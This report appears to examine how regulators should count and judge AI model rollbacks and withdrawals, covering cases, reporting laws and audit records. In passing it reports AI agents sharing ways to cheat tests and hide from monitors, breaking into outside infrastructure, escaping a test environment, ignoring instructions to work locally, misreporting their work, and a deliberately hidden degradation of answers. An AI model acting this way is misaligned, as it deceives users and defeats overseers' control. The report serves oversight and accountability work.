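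Leaving out ordered withdrawals would favour any company that refused to act until a government forced it to. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If he had agreed, users would still have lost the model, but a count of voluntary withdrawals would have gone up by one. It is better to count ordered withdrawals too, and to record whether the company acted on its own, at an official's request, or under an order from a government or court. A regulator that wants to know how quickly a developer responds to faults can then exclude the ordered cases.

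The record should also show when a company went further than an order required. The US directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic disabled the models for Americans too because it could not distinguish them from other users.

This event was a withdrawal followed by a reinstatement, not a pause. An intention to restore a model should count only if it comes from whoever can end the suspension. Anthropic said it was working to restore access as soon as possible, but it did not have the power to do so. The nearest thing to a qualifying statement was an unnamed US official's remark that a fix could resolve the stand-off. The event also counts as a single reversal, because one order over one reported weakness removed both products.

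### Models stopped or held back before release

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that in tests the model was less prone to laziness than earlier ones, but was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and would continue a task without asking the user's permission. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on both honesty and asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

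The decision is a cancellation in Pearl's headline and a delay in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Either way, it does not count as a rollback or post-release withdrawal, because OpenAI had not released the model. Pre-release assurance worked in this case, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update and then had to roll it back. If a regulator counted both events the same way, a company that caught a fault before release would look no better than one that missed it.

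A developer with no reversals may have excellent tests or may have been lucky, and a record of the models its tests stopped before release would help to tell which. However, developers routinely build and discard many candidate models, and outsiders hear about these only if the company chooses to disclose them. A separate list, kept out of the total of reversals, can solve part of this problem by including only models that a developer had scheduled for release and then stopped for a safety reason.

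Google's restriction of Gemini 4 Argon was the first stage of a launch, and so a different kind of event, though that week's headlines made it look similar. On 30 September Google said it would keep the model from the public for now (Digital Journal, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Trusted cyber defenders received it first, without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work, and Google planned to admit developers, businesses and consumers later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that all these groups were getting access.

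OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in much the same way at the start of September. It slowed the release to add safety tests after deciding that the model's hacking ability might reach the level it calls "critical", and then gave access to a limited set of organisations first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Neither model's launch was a reversal, because nobody outside the company lost a model, a version or a function that they already had. Counting launches that were narrower than planned would arguably capture companies changing their minds for safety reasons, which the count is supposed to detect. But it would include cases where the public was never exposed to the fault, if there was one. It would also discourage staged releases, which let developers find faults while few people are using a model.

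### Models that only staff use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model after failures that its earlier tests had missed.

Deciding whether to count an internal pause is harder than deciding about GPT-6.1 Astra. Staff are users too, and a fault that reaches them has got past at least some of the company's checks. Internal models may also be more capable than anything on sale. The main argument against counting these pauses is that almost everything outsiders know about them comes from companies that chose to publish, so the count would mostly penalise openness. Internal pauses belong on a second separate list, unless the regulator can make every developer disclose them. Incident reporting duties may cover some of these pauses.

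### Reversals that give something back

Some reversals restore something a company had removed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it intended the model to replace GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman promised that weekend to bring GPT-4o back. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that he conceded OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. Subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that it was back in ChatGPT by 13 August.

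When OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August, it removed no hazard and may have restored one, since the older model was more sycophantic than GPT-5. A headline count would still include the return, because OpenAI had publicly reversed a major product decision within a week. Such a count would treat the April rollback, which reduced a risk, and the August return, which may have increased it, as the same kind of event.

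The analyst should therefore record whether each reversal removed a hazard or gave users back a model, a function or a freedom. Only reversals that removed a hazard go into the count. The rest go on a list of restorations, which is still useful to a regulator because it shows when public pressure led a company to bring back something it had replaced or restricted.

Direction is harder to judge in a case from June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model's 319-page system card, where Anthropic sets out its safety findings, disclosed a hidden limit. When Fable 5 detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, it would give weaker answers without telling the user. Its restrictions on cybersecurity and biology instead passed the request to a less powerful model and showed the user a notice. Anthropic estimated that the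 hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms.

Researchers protested within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said the practice was appalling, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic said it had made the wrong trade-off and would keep the limit but make it visible.

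This change counts as a restoration because it let users know again what they were getting. The limit was not an escaped defect, since Anthropic had intended it and described it in its own documents. The change arguably did remove a hazard, because a researcher who unknowingly relies on a deliberately weakened answer may draw wrong conclusions from it. A regulator concerned mainly with honesty towards customers could reasonably classify the change differently, provided it treated every developer's hidden limits the same way.

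Two days after this change, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 under the government's order. Someone counting headlines would have recorded two reversals in the model's first four days, but only the second was a response to fears that the model was not restricted enough. Anthropic made the first after complaints that it had restricted the model unfairly.

### Retirements and outages

Developers regularly retire old models when better or cheaper ones arrive. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 was such a retirement, since the company did not cite a fault as the reason. Counting retirements would mostly measure how often a company updates its products.

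A company embarrassed by a fault could call a withdrawal a retirement. Analysts cannot observe its motives, so they should start from the dates, which are public. If a developer removes a model earlier than it had told customers it would, or soon after credible reports of a serious fault, analysts should presume a reversal unless the company shows another reason. This presumption will sometimes be wrong, for instance when a product fails commercially soon after launch, but the company is well placed to correct the error.

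An outage, in which a service stops working without anyone deciding to stop it, gives a regulator evidence about reliability but does not count as a reversal. Taking a service offline to contain a fault does count, because the company chose to do it, even though users may see the same error message. Goldman recalls that developers complained earlier in 2026 that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had made it perform worse. Undoing a change that only lowered quality would be a rollback, but a safety regulator would not need to investigate it.

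### Layers and severity

A developer often changes several layers of a system to fix one fault. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt before it restored the older version of the model. Anthropic closed access to Fable 5 and later tightened its filter. Each case should count as one event, and its entry should list every layer the company changed. Otherwise a developer that quickly made a partial fix and completed it later would have a higher total than one that waited.

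Tightening a filter normally counts as a fix, but it counts as a reversal when it removes something the product was built to do, as X's limits on Grok's image editing did in January 2026. Blocking an individual who breaks the rules is ordinary enforcement. These distinctions might lead developers to choose filters over rollbacks, so the analyst should log large filter changes even when they don't count as reversals.

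Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort an attacker would need, and how easily someone could find the technique. The bypass that led to the June order would probably score low on the first criterion if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things. The scale does not apply to sycophancy, abuse or other faults that appear without an attacker.

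A regulator could use three broader levels of severity. A minor fault makes a product wrong, annoying or embarrassing. A serious fault could plausibly lead to injury, illegal material, abuse of identifiable people or substantial losses. A critical fault could contribute to deaths on a large scale or to the failure of essential services. The rating should depend on what could plausibly have happened, for the same reason that HSE includes near misses among its indicators.

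GPT-4o's encouragement of disordered eating and Grok's antisemitic abuse of a woman in a screenshot were serious by this test. The fault in Gemini's historical pictures was probably minor, so the log would include one of the industry's best-known pauses but the count would not. Some readers will disagree, since Google considered the fault bad enough to keep the feature off for six months. Counting every reversal regardless of severity would avoid this dispute and leave companies less room to play down their faults, but it would also fill the total with trivial corrections. The better compromise is to log every reversal, count only those with serious or critical faults, and have someone other than the developer rate the severity.

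When an event's rating is disputed, as in the Fable 5 case, the regulator should publish its total both with and without the event until there is enough public evidence to settle the dispute. In that case, the government treated the bypass as a threat to national security, while Anthropic treated it as trivial.

### How EU law defines withdrawal and recall

The EU's AI Act uses some of these words with different meanings. It defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after the provider has made it available to deployers, the organisations and professionals who use it (European Commission, *Article 3*). A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*, as worded after the Act's 2026 amendments). Taking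 a model away from existing users is a withdrawal in ordinary speech and under the rules here, but is closer to a recall under the Act. Anthropic also spoke of "recalling" a model when it objected to the June order.

The legal definitions are broader than these rules because they do not mention cause, direction or severity, so retiring GPT-4o in favour of GPT-5 would fit the phrase "taking out of service". The definitions are also narrower, because they refer to whole AI systems. ChatGPT kept running when OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, and the rest of Gemini kept running when Google paused its generation of pictures of people. It is unclear whether either step disabled a "system" in the Act's sense.

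The Act and the counting rules largely agree on unreleased models. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, according to the definition included in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*. A model such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which was stopped before anyone outside the company received it, would therefore be neither withdrawn nor recalled under the Act. The same seems to hold for a model that only staff use.

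*Article 93* of the Act allows the European Commission, where necessary and appropriate, to request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request other measures to reduce risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, but the clause on withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue, during which the provider can offer commitments.

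This is closer to the statutory process Anthropic asked for than a directive with a 90-minute deadline, although the dialogue is optional. However, a provider might take a model down during the dialogue so that the Commission never makes a formal request, and the event would then look voluntary. This is another reason to record reversals made at an official's request separately from those a company decides on alone. EU regulators will need to use the Act's terms in legal documents, and can avoid confusion by entering the legal label beside the analyst's own.

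### The decision rule

The analyst works down the table and stops at the first answer that rules an event out of the count. Excluded events stay in the log, with the reason.

| Question | Count the event if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Release:** did anyone outside the company lose something they had? | People lost a model, a version or a function | List safety stops of scheduled models, and pauses of internal models, separately. A staged launch is not a reversal |
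| **Cause:** why did it happen? | The developer or an official acted on a fault, on misuse or on credible evidence of risk | Exclude outages and planned retirements. Presume a reversal if the model went earlier than announced or soon after reports of a serious fault |
| **Direction:** what did the step do to the hazard? | It removed or reduced the hazard, or aimed to | Put it on the list of restorations. If one announcement did both, split it |
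| **Who decided:** the company alone, the company at an official's request, or a government or court? | Any of these applies. Report the three groups separately, and note any step beyond what an order required | Write "unknown" and ask the company |
| **Layer:** did the developer change weights, system prompt, filter, feature or access? | The change undid all or part of the release. Enter one reversal per fault, however many layers or products it affected | Log a tighter filter as a fix if the product can still do what its developer built it to do. Ignore blocks on individual rule-breakers |
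| **Severity:** what could plausibly have happened? | The fault was serious or critical in the view of someone other than the developer | Log minor faults only. If the rating is in dispute, publish the total with and without the event |

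## Finding the events: company notices and reporting laws

An analyst can apply the decision rule only to publicly known events. None of the laws described below creates a public register of reversals, so outsiders must compile a list from what companies, journalists and users publish. The more reliable sources tend to cover fewer events.

### What each public source leaves out

A company's postmortem is usually the best source, because only the company has the exact deployment times and test results. But companies tend to write postmortems only after a fault has embarrassed them in public, and they choose what to include. For example, OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o rollback did not mention the Slack channel where, according to employees, staff had discussed sycophancy before the launch.

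Release notes are the closest thing to a public log because they list changes by date, but the company decides which changes to include and how much to say about each. The prompts that xAI publishes on GitHub provide a more exact record, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of each file and anyone can see when an instruction was added or removed. This record doesn't cover changes to the weights or filters.

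Status pages record outages, often to the minute. They are much less useful for faults in behaviour, because a model can give terrible answers while the service runs normally, as xAI said Grok's did during its August 2026 glitch.

System cards describe a model's tests and safeguards at launch, so they cannot record a later withdrawal. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it published its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches", so a smaller update might not get one. A card can still contain facts that appear nowhere else at the time, such as the hidden limit that Anthropic disclosed in the card for Claude Fable 5.

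Incident databases save an analyst some searching but have the same gaps as their sources. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that builds its entries from press articles. One entry, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025), covers a study of deception by language models. The monitor classed it as a hazard because the study described plausible future harm but no actual harm. This is a sensible way to sort incidents, but it does not show whether a developer took anything out of service.

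Journalists can find what companies would rather not disclose, as the New York Times did with GPT-4o, but they mostly cover well-known products and dramatic failures. User complaints come earliest but are the hardest to interpret. A user who gets a strange answer can't tell whether the model has changed, the company is running a trial on a few accounts, or the answer happened by chance.

### Silent changes and how to detect them

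OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o in advance, and users noticed it because the flattery was so blatant. If the fault had been subtler, the company could have released and reversed the update within a week without outsiders knowing. The unannounced changes to Claude Code also became known through users.

Outsiders can look for changes in a hosted model by sending it the same questions at regular intervals and comparing the answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently each time, they need enough answers to tell a real change from random variation.

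Suppose a monitor collects 200 of a model's responses to users' bad ideas each week, and the model endorses 20% of the ideas in the first week and 35% in the second. That difference is more than three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such samples, so the model has probably changed. A rise from 20% to 25% would be only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The monitor would need roughly 560 responses a week for that smaller rise to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance.

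If the endorsement rate later fell back to 20% and other answers also returned to their old pattern, the most likely explanation would be a rollback. However, a new version that repaired the fault might give the same answers, and the answers would not show whether the developer had changed the weights or the system prompt. The monitor would also miss any behaviour its questions did not cover. A monitor that reached GPT-4o only through the interface for other companies' software might have missed an update made in ChatGPT.

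The Decoder's tests of Grok in April 2025 were a small, informal version of this, and they also did not show what caused the shift.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a stop from traces the model left outside the company. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant programming wiki as a message board. They exchanged tips for cheating on the tests OpenAI was giving them and for hiding from human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by the agents. The activity ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the wiki, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had found out and shut the agents down. Such a stop would belong on the separate list for internal models, but the public record contained no company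 notice of it.

### How openness affects the count

OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it in early September 2026. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In July, OpenAI had disclosed a more serious case, in which its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure during an internal evaluation.

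OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the wiki episode because it considered it another example of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended), similar to examples it had already shared. According to its statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, neither OpenAI nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that does not look like a traditional security incident. The explanation is plausible, but it shows how much a public count depends on how the company classifies events. If a developer decides that a new event resembles an old one, the new event may never be counted.

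On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour it had observed over the previous six months. By the end of the month its reporting site listed nine incidents, according to *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). In one, from May, an internal model used a private access token to see another team's work on a mathematics problem, after staff had twice told it to work only locally. In another, on 20 September, a research model got out of its restricted test environment and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run in under three hours.

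Most of the nine reports concerned models in training, and one described an attack that OpenAI had demonstrated under controlled conditions, so they do not amount to nine reversals. But counts of reversals share a weakness with counts of these incidents, which is that both depend partly on when companies look for problems and disclose them. A tally of the incidents by publication date would show a surge in September, but much of the increase came from a company searching its old logs and publishing what it found. Sam Altman said OpenAI was still working through petabytes of records, and *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that outside researchers were also finding more affected sites.

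Because companies disclose reversals at different rates, public counts can rank them in the wrong order. If one developer makes ten reversals and publishes eight, while another makes twenty and publishes four, the first appears to have made twice as many when it actually made half as many. Analysts should date each event by when it happened, and separately record when it became public and who revealed it. If journalists revealed nearly all of a company's known reversals, the company has probably made others that remain undiscovered.

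### What three sets of rules require

Reporting laws could reduce this bias by giving every developer the same duty to report. As of December 2026, the main ones for frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice.

| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | California Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable authority such as the police | In force since 1 January 2026 |
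| **RAISE Act** | Nearly the same definition | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services; urgent cases as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| **EU AI Act and code** | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The Act says "without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

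The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. These include unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights that causes death or bodily injury; loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury; and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

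The last kind requires no injury. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's incident reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It does not have to cover what the developer did in response. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must publish an anonymised annual summary. Members of the public can also report incidents through the confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

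New York's reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), require the same four items and also keep reports confidential. The first annual summary is due in 2028. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened registration for large developers on 10 November and announced an enforcement unit a week later. The maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In California, the maximum is $1 million per violation.

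The EU AI Act has two separate reporting duties. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, while Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. Article 55 is therefore the one relevant to a rollback of a model like GPT-4o.

The reporting deadlines come from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though some press reports credit them to Article 55 itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists the deadlines as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Both periods start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Developers can show compliance without following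 the code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

A report under the code contains far more than the American forms require. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it includes a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. The developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

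### Would the laws have caught the known cases?

The Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok reversals happened before any of these duties applied. The table shows what would have happened if the rules had been in force and covered the models. The two state laws might not have covered them, because both apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers often do not publish that figure. The last row adds the misuse of Grok's image tools, which occurred after SB 53 and the EU duties had taken effect.

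| Case | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini images, February 2024 | No. Nobody was injured and the pictures posed no catastrophic risk | Probably not, since inaccurate pictures are hard to call serious harm |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Probably not. Even with proof of injury, flattering a vulnerable user is not clearly a loss of control | Possibly, if evidence linked this update to serious harm to someone's health |
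| Grok's public replies, July 2025 | No. Abusive posts do not meet any of the four definitions | Arguable, if the abuse of an identifiable woman counts as serious harm to her rights |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Probably not, despite the harm to the people shown | A stronger case, because the images affected the rights of many identifiable people |

The state definitions are too narrow to cover Grok's earlier failure in May 2025. The unauthorised change was to the prompt, but the laws refer only to the weights and also require a death or an injury.

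Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the American transparency laws would not cover the OpenAI incidents of 2026, which involved more dangerous behaviour. California's deception trigger comes closest to applying, since the wiki agents shared ways to hide from human monitors, but the state would have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. The Next Web points out that the wiki episode fits none of the code's categories cleanly.

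The European Commission nevertheless confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki. It did not say when, so it is unclear whether the regulator first learned of the event from OpenAI, before the public knew, or from the Reuters story.

Enforcement is too recent to settle how far the EU duty extends. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies, and lawyers disagreed about the Act's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

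None of these laws specifically requires a developer to report a rollback. In the EU, a developer would report a rollback as a corrective action if it followed a serious incident. In California and New York, a developer could report a critical safety incident without mentioning that it had withdrawn the model.

The American laws require a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, but not when it withdraws one. Large developers decide, in their own safety frameworks, which modifications are substantial enough to report. New York could fill some of this gap without a new statute. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office may add reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It is unclear whether that power extends to rollbacks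 prompted by less serious faults.

### Anthropic's promises to the US government

When the government lifted its controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed to quickly investigate any significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse and notify the appropriate officials. It also agreed to let those officials test the safeguards it builds in response, to share its threat reports with them before publication, and to join a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

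These promises cover some events that the state laws don't, since a jailbreak can be significant before anyone is hurt. But they set no deadline and do not define "significant". Anthropic regarded the bypass behind the June order as minor, so the promises, read literally, might not have required it to notify anyone. Its proposed severity scale could eventually define the term. Neither the scale nor the promises cover faults such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, and the promises do not commit Anthropic to reporting a rollback.

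### The minimum record

A regulator should ask each developer for a log of every update to a released model, filed on a fixed schedule whether or not anything went wrong. If it asked only about reversals, it would depend on each developer to decide what counted as one. With the full log, an auditor could find a version that the developer withdrew after three days without an announcement, and the regulator could calculate what share of updates were reversed.

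"Update" should cover changes at every layer, from weights to general access. That could produce thousands of entries, many of them trivial, so developers should be able to export the basic fields automatically from their deployment systems. Staff would need to add detail only for major updates and reversals.

| Record | Minimum contents |
|---|---|
| Every update | Version before and after; layer changed; purpose; start and end of rollout; share of users who received it; link to any public notice |
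| Major updates | Also the tests that could have blocked release, their results, and any objections from staff |
| Every reversal | The update it undid; the version or function users were left with; first credible sign of the fault and who found it; times of the first mitigation and the end of exposure; estimated number of people exposed; known harm; cause; who ordered the step |
| Later changes | Reinstatement, for whom and with what new tests; corrections to earlier entries, with dates |

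Developers should keep the old entries when they correct them, because explanations change, as OpenAI's did within days of the GPT-4o rollback. They should also keep the weights and prompts they replace for a fixed period. An inspector could then test both versions with the same questions and check whether the update introduced the fault the company reported.

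## Judging whether a reversal shows weak testing or a good response

A regulator with a complete log of updates and reversals would still have to decide whether each reversal counts for or against the developer. For example, some critics treated the GPT-4o rollback as proof that OpenAI's testing was broken, while OpenAI presented it partly as a lesson it could have learned only from real use.

### The case that a reversal shows weak testing

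Withdrawing a model because of a serious fault shows that the developer's checks did not keep the fault from users. On this view, the developer deserves little credit for acting quickly, because its users have already tested the model without agreeing to do so.

In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress from both parties told Elon Musk that Grok's output demonstrated "clear and significant gaps" in xAI's review process before deployment. Mowshowitz (2025) made a similar argument about OpenAI in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, writing that sycophancy was one of the most likely failures and not hard to test for, and that the company had ignored the experts who noticed it. He complained that OpenAI tests only for particular problems and not for worrying behaviour in general. He wanted a test for every goal in the company's published principles,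 and a veto for its expert testers, so that if they agreed something seemed wrong, the company would have to convince them before it could launch.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared AI to the car industry. Baronchelli said nobody would debate whether a carmaker should release a vehicle knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. The comparison fits GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026, because OpenAI knew about the fault. It is less useful when the developer did not know, and the regulator then has to ask whether the developer should have known.

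### The case that a reversal shows a good response

Some faults are too rare for any practical test to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing the fault, and would need to test about 300,000 for a 95% chance. If 500 million people then have one conversation each, about 5,000 will get a dangerous answer.

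Other faults depend on circumstances that a test does not reproduce. Baronchelli added that testing AI agents one at a time cannot always predict how they will behave together, because the size of the group can change the outcome. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, also commenting on the Astra decision, said testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in new situations, so developers need ways to detect bad behaviour and intervene.

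O'Brien and colleagues made an early and detailed case for this kind of readiness in 2023, when they found very little public work on what developers should do after release. They adapted a four-part process from cybersecurity:

- **Preparation:** the developer decides in advance what would trigger a correction, who has the authority to order it, and what customers can fall back on.
- **Monitoring:** staff collect data on how people use the model and pass worrying cases to the people who can act.
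- **Execution:** the developer makes the correction and tells regulators and customers.
- **Follow-up:** the developer repairs the model, restores service, and uses what it has learned to improve the earlier stages.

They also suggested writing the possibility of withdrawal into customers' contracts. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit on users' requests after a long period of safe use. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and journalists discover that opposition forces are using them to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose services are critical to safety. Tests at launch could hardly have found this danger, because the company raised the limit later.

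A year later, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the argument that even strong assessments before release may miss some risks. A developer that never reverses a release may therefore have been lucky or failed to look for problems, though it might also have excellent tests, few users or a habit of releasing slowly. Regulators should not treat the absence of reversals as proof of safety.

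These arguments don't justify releasing first and fixing later. O'Brien and colleagues thought the emphasis on testing before release was warranted because safety engineers prefer to design hazards out. They also warned that small updates are risky if nobody assesses them first. OpenAI wrote that "our evals won't catch everything", but it was referring to subtle or emerging problems such as changes in tone. It said it tested extensively before launch for the frontier risks it knew about.

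### Two verdicts for each event

The same reversal can show both weak testing before release and a good response afterwards. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o rollback to a good report on a service outage. In the same post, he said OpenAI's biggest mistake was following the results of automated tests and user trials over the judgment of its expert testers.

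An analyst should therefore reach one verdict on testing and another on response. Seven questions help with this.

| Question | How to use the answer |
|---|---|
| Was the fault of a known kind? | Testing looks worse if researchers, rivals or the developer's own rules had already described the fault |
| Was there a test for it? | If not, the developer left a gap. If there was, find out why it missed the fault |
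| Did anyone override a warning? | If so, the problem lies with the decision to release, and more tests alone will not solve it |
| Who found it? | Response looks better if staff or automated monitoring found the fault before journalists or users did |
| How fast did exposure end? | Compare the time with how quickly harm was building up, and check whether any users remained exposed |
| Had it happened before? | A repeat counts against testing, and also against the response to the earlier event |
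| Did the checks change afterwards? | Look for a new test, evidence that the developer uses it, and results on cases it was not built around |

The last question needs care because a developer can train a model to pass the one test it failed. Barez warned that this may not fix the underlying problem and asked for evidence that an improvement holds beyond the original tests.

"Unknown" has to be an acceptable answer when the public evidence doesn't settle the question. John Pressman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought OpenAI had published too little to show whether the GPT-4o update was a minor deployment error or an emergency. Mowshowitz agreed that the cause in training was still unclear, but thought there was enough information to condemn the decision to launch.

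### Allowing for hindsight

Once a fault is public, the test that would have caught it looks obvious, but before release it was one of hundreds that staff might have run. To be fair to the developer, the analyst should describe a test that a competent team could have designed from what it knew at the time, then estimate what it would have cost and whether it would have caught the fault. Developers should be willing to spend more on looking for faults that could do more harm.

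Testing for sycophancy took little effort. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025) presented a sycophancy test that Thacker and a friend had built. It was published on 30 April, five days after OpenAI finished rolling out the update. They already knew what to look for, so their work isn't evidence that the problem could have been foreseen. However, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had identified the risk in 2021 and that OpenAI was already working on its own sycophancy tests when it released the update.

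It is less certain that a test would have stopped the release. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company definitely should have had tests for sycophancy, but he asked what they would have shown. The version that ChatGPT was already using was also too flattering, so comparing the new version with it might have shown only a modest increase. Someone at OpenAI would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much.

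A fault that users find quickly may still be rare. When a model has hundreds of millions of users, somebody will run into even a rare fault within hours. Running the proposed test on the withdrawn version would show how often the fault occurs.

### Gemini: weak testing, good response

Google had deliberately tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so its testers had good reason to ask when a range would be wrong. They could have requested a few hundred pictures of historical figures and of people whose ethnicity the prompt specified, and checked the results. This would probably have taken one person a few days, and it would very likely have exposed the problem, given how easily users produced examples.

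Google's leaders more or less accepted this. Sergey Brin, the company's cofounder, said the failure was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised staff better launch processes and "robust evals and red-teaming" in a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024). The verdict of weak testing applies only to the inaccurate pictures, because Raghavan left unclear whether the refusals began before launch.

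Google responded well once the complaints spread. It paused the whole function the next morning and kept it off until it had a replacement. The main doubt is how soon Google detected the problem. If it had received complaints earlier and ignored them, its response would look worse.

### GPT-4o: weak testing, quick but incomplete response

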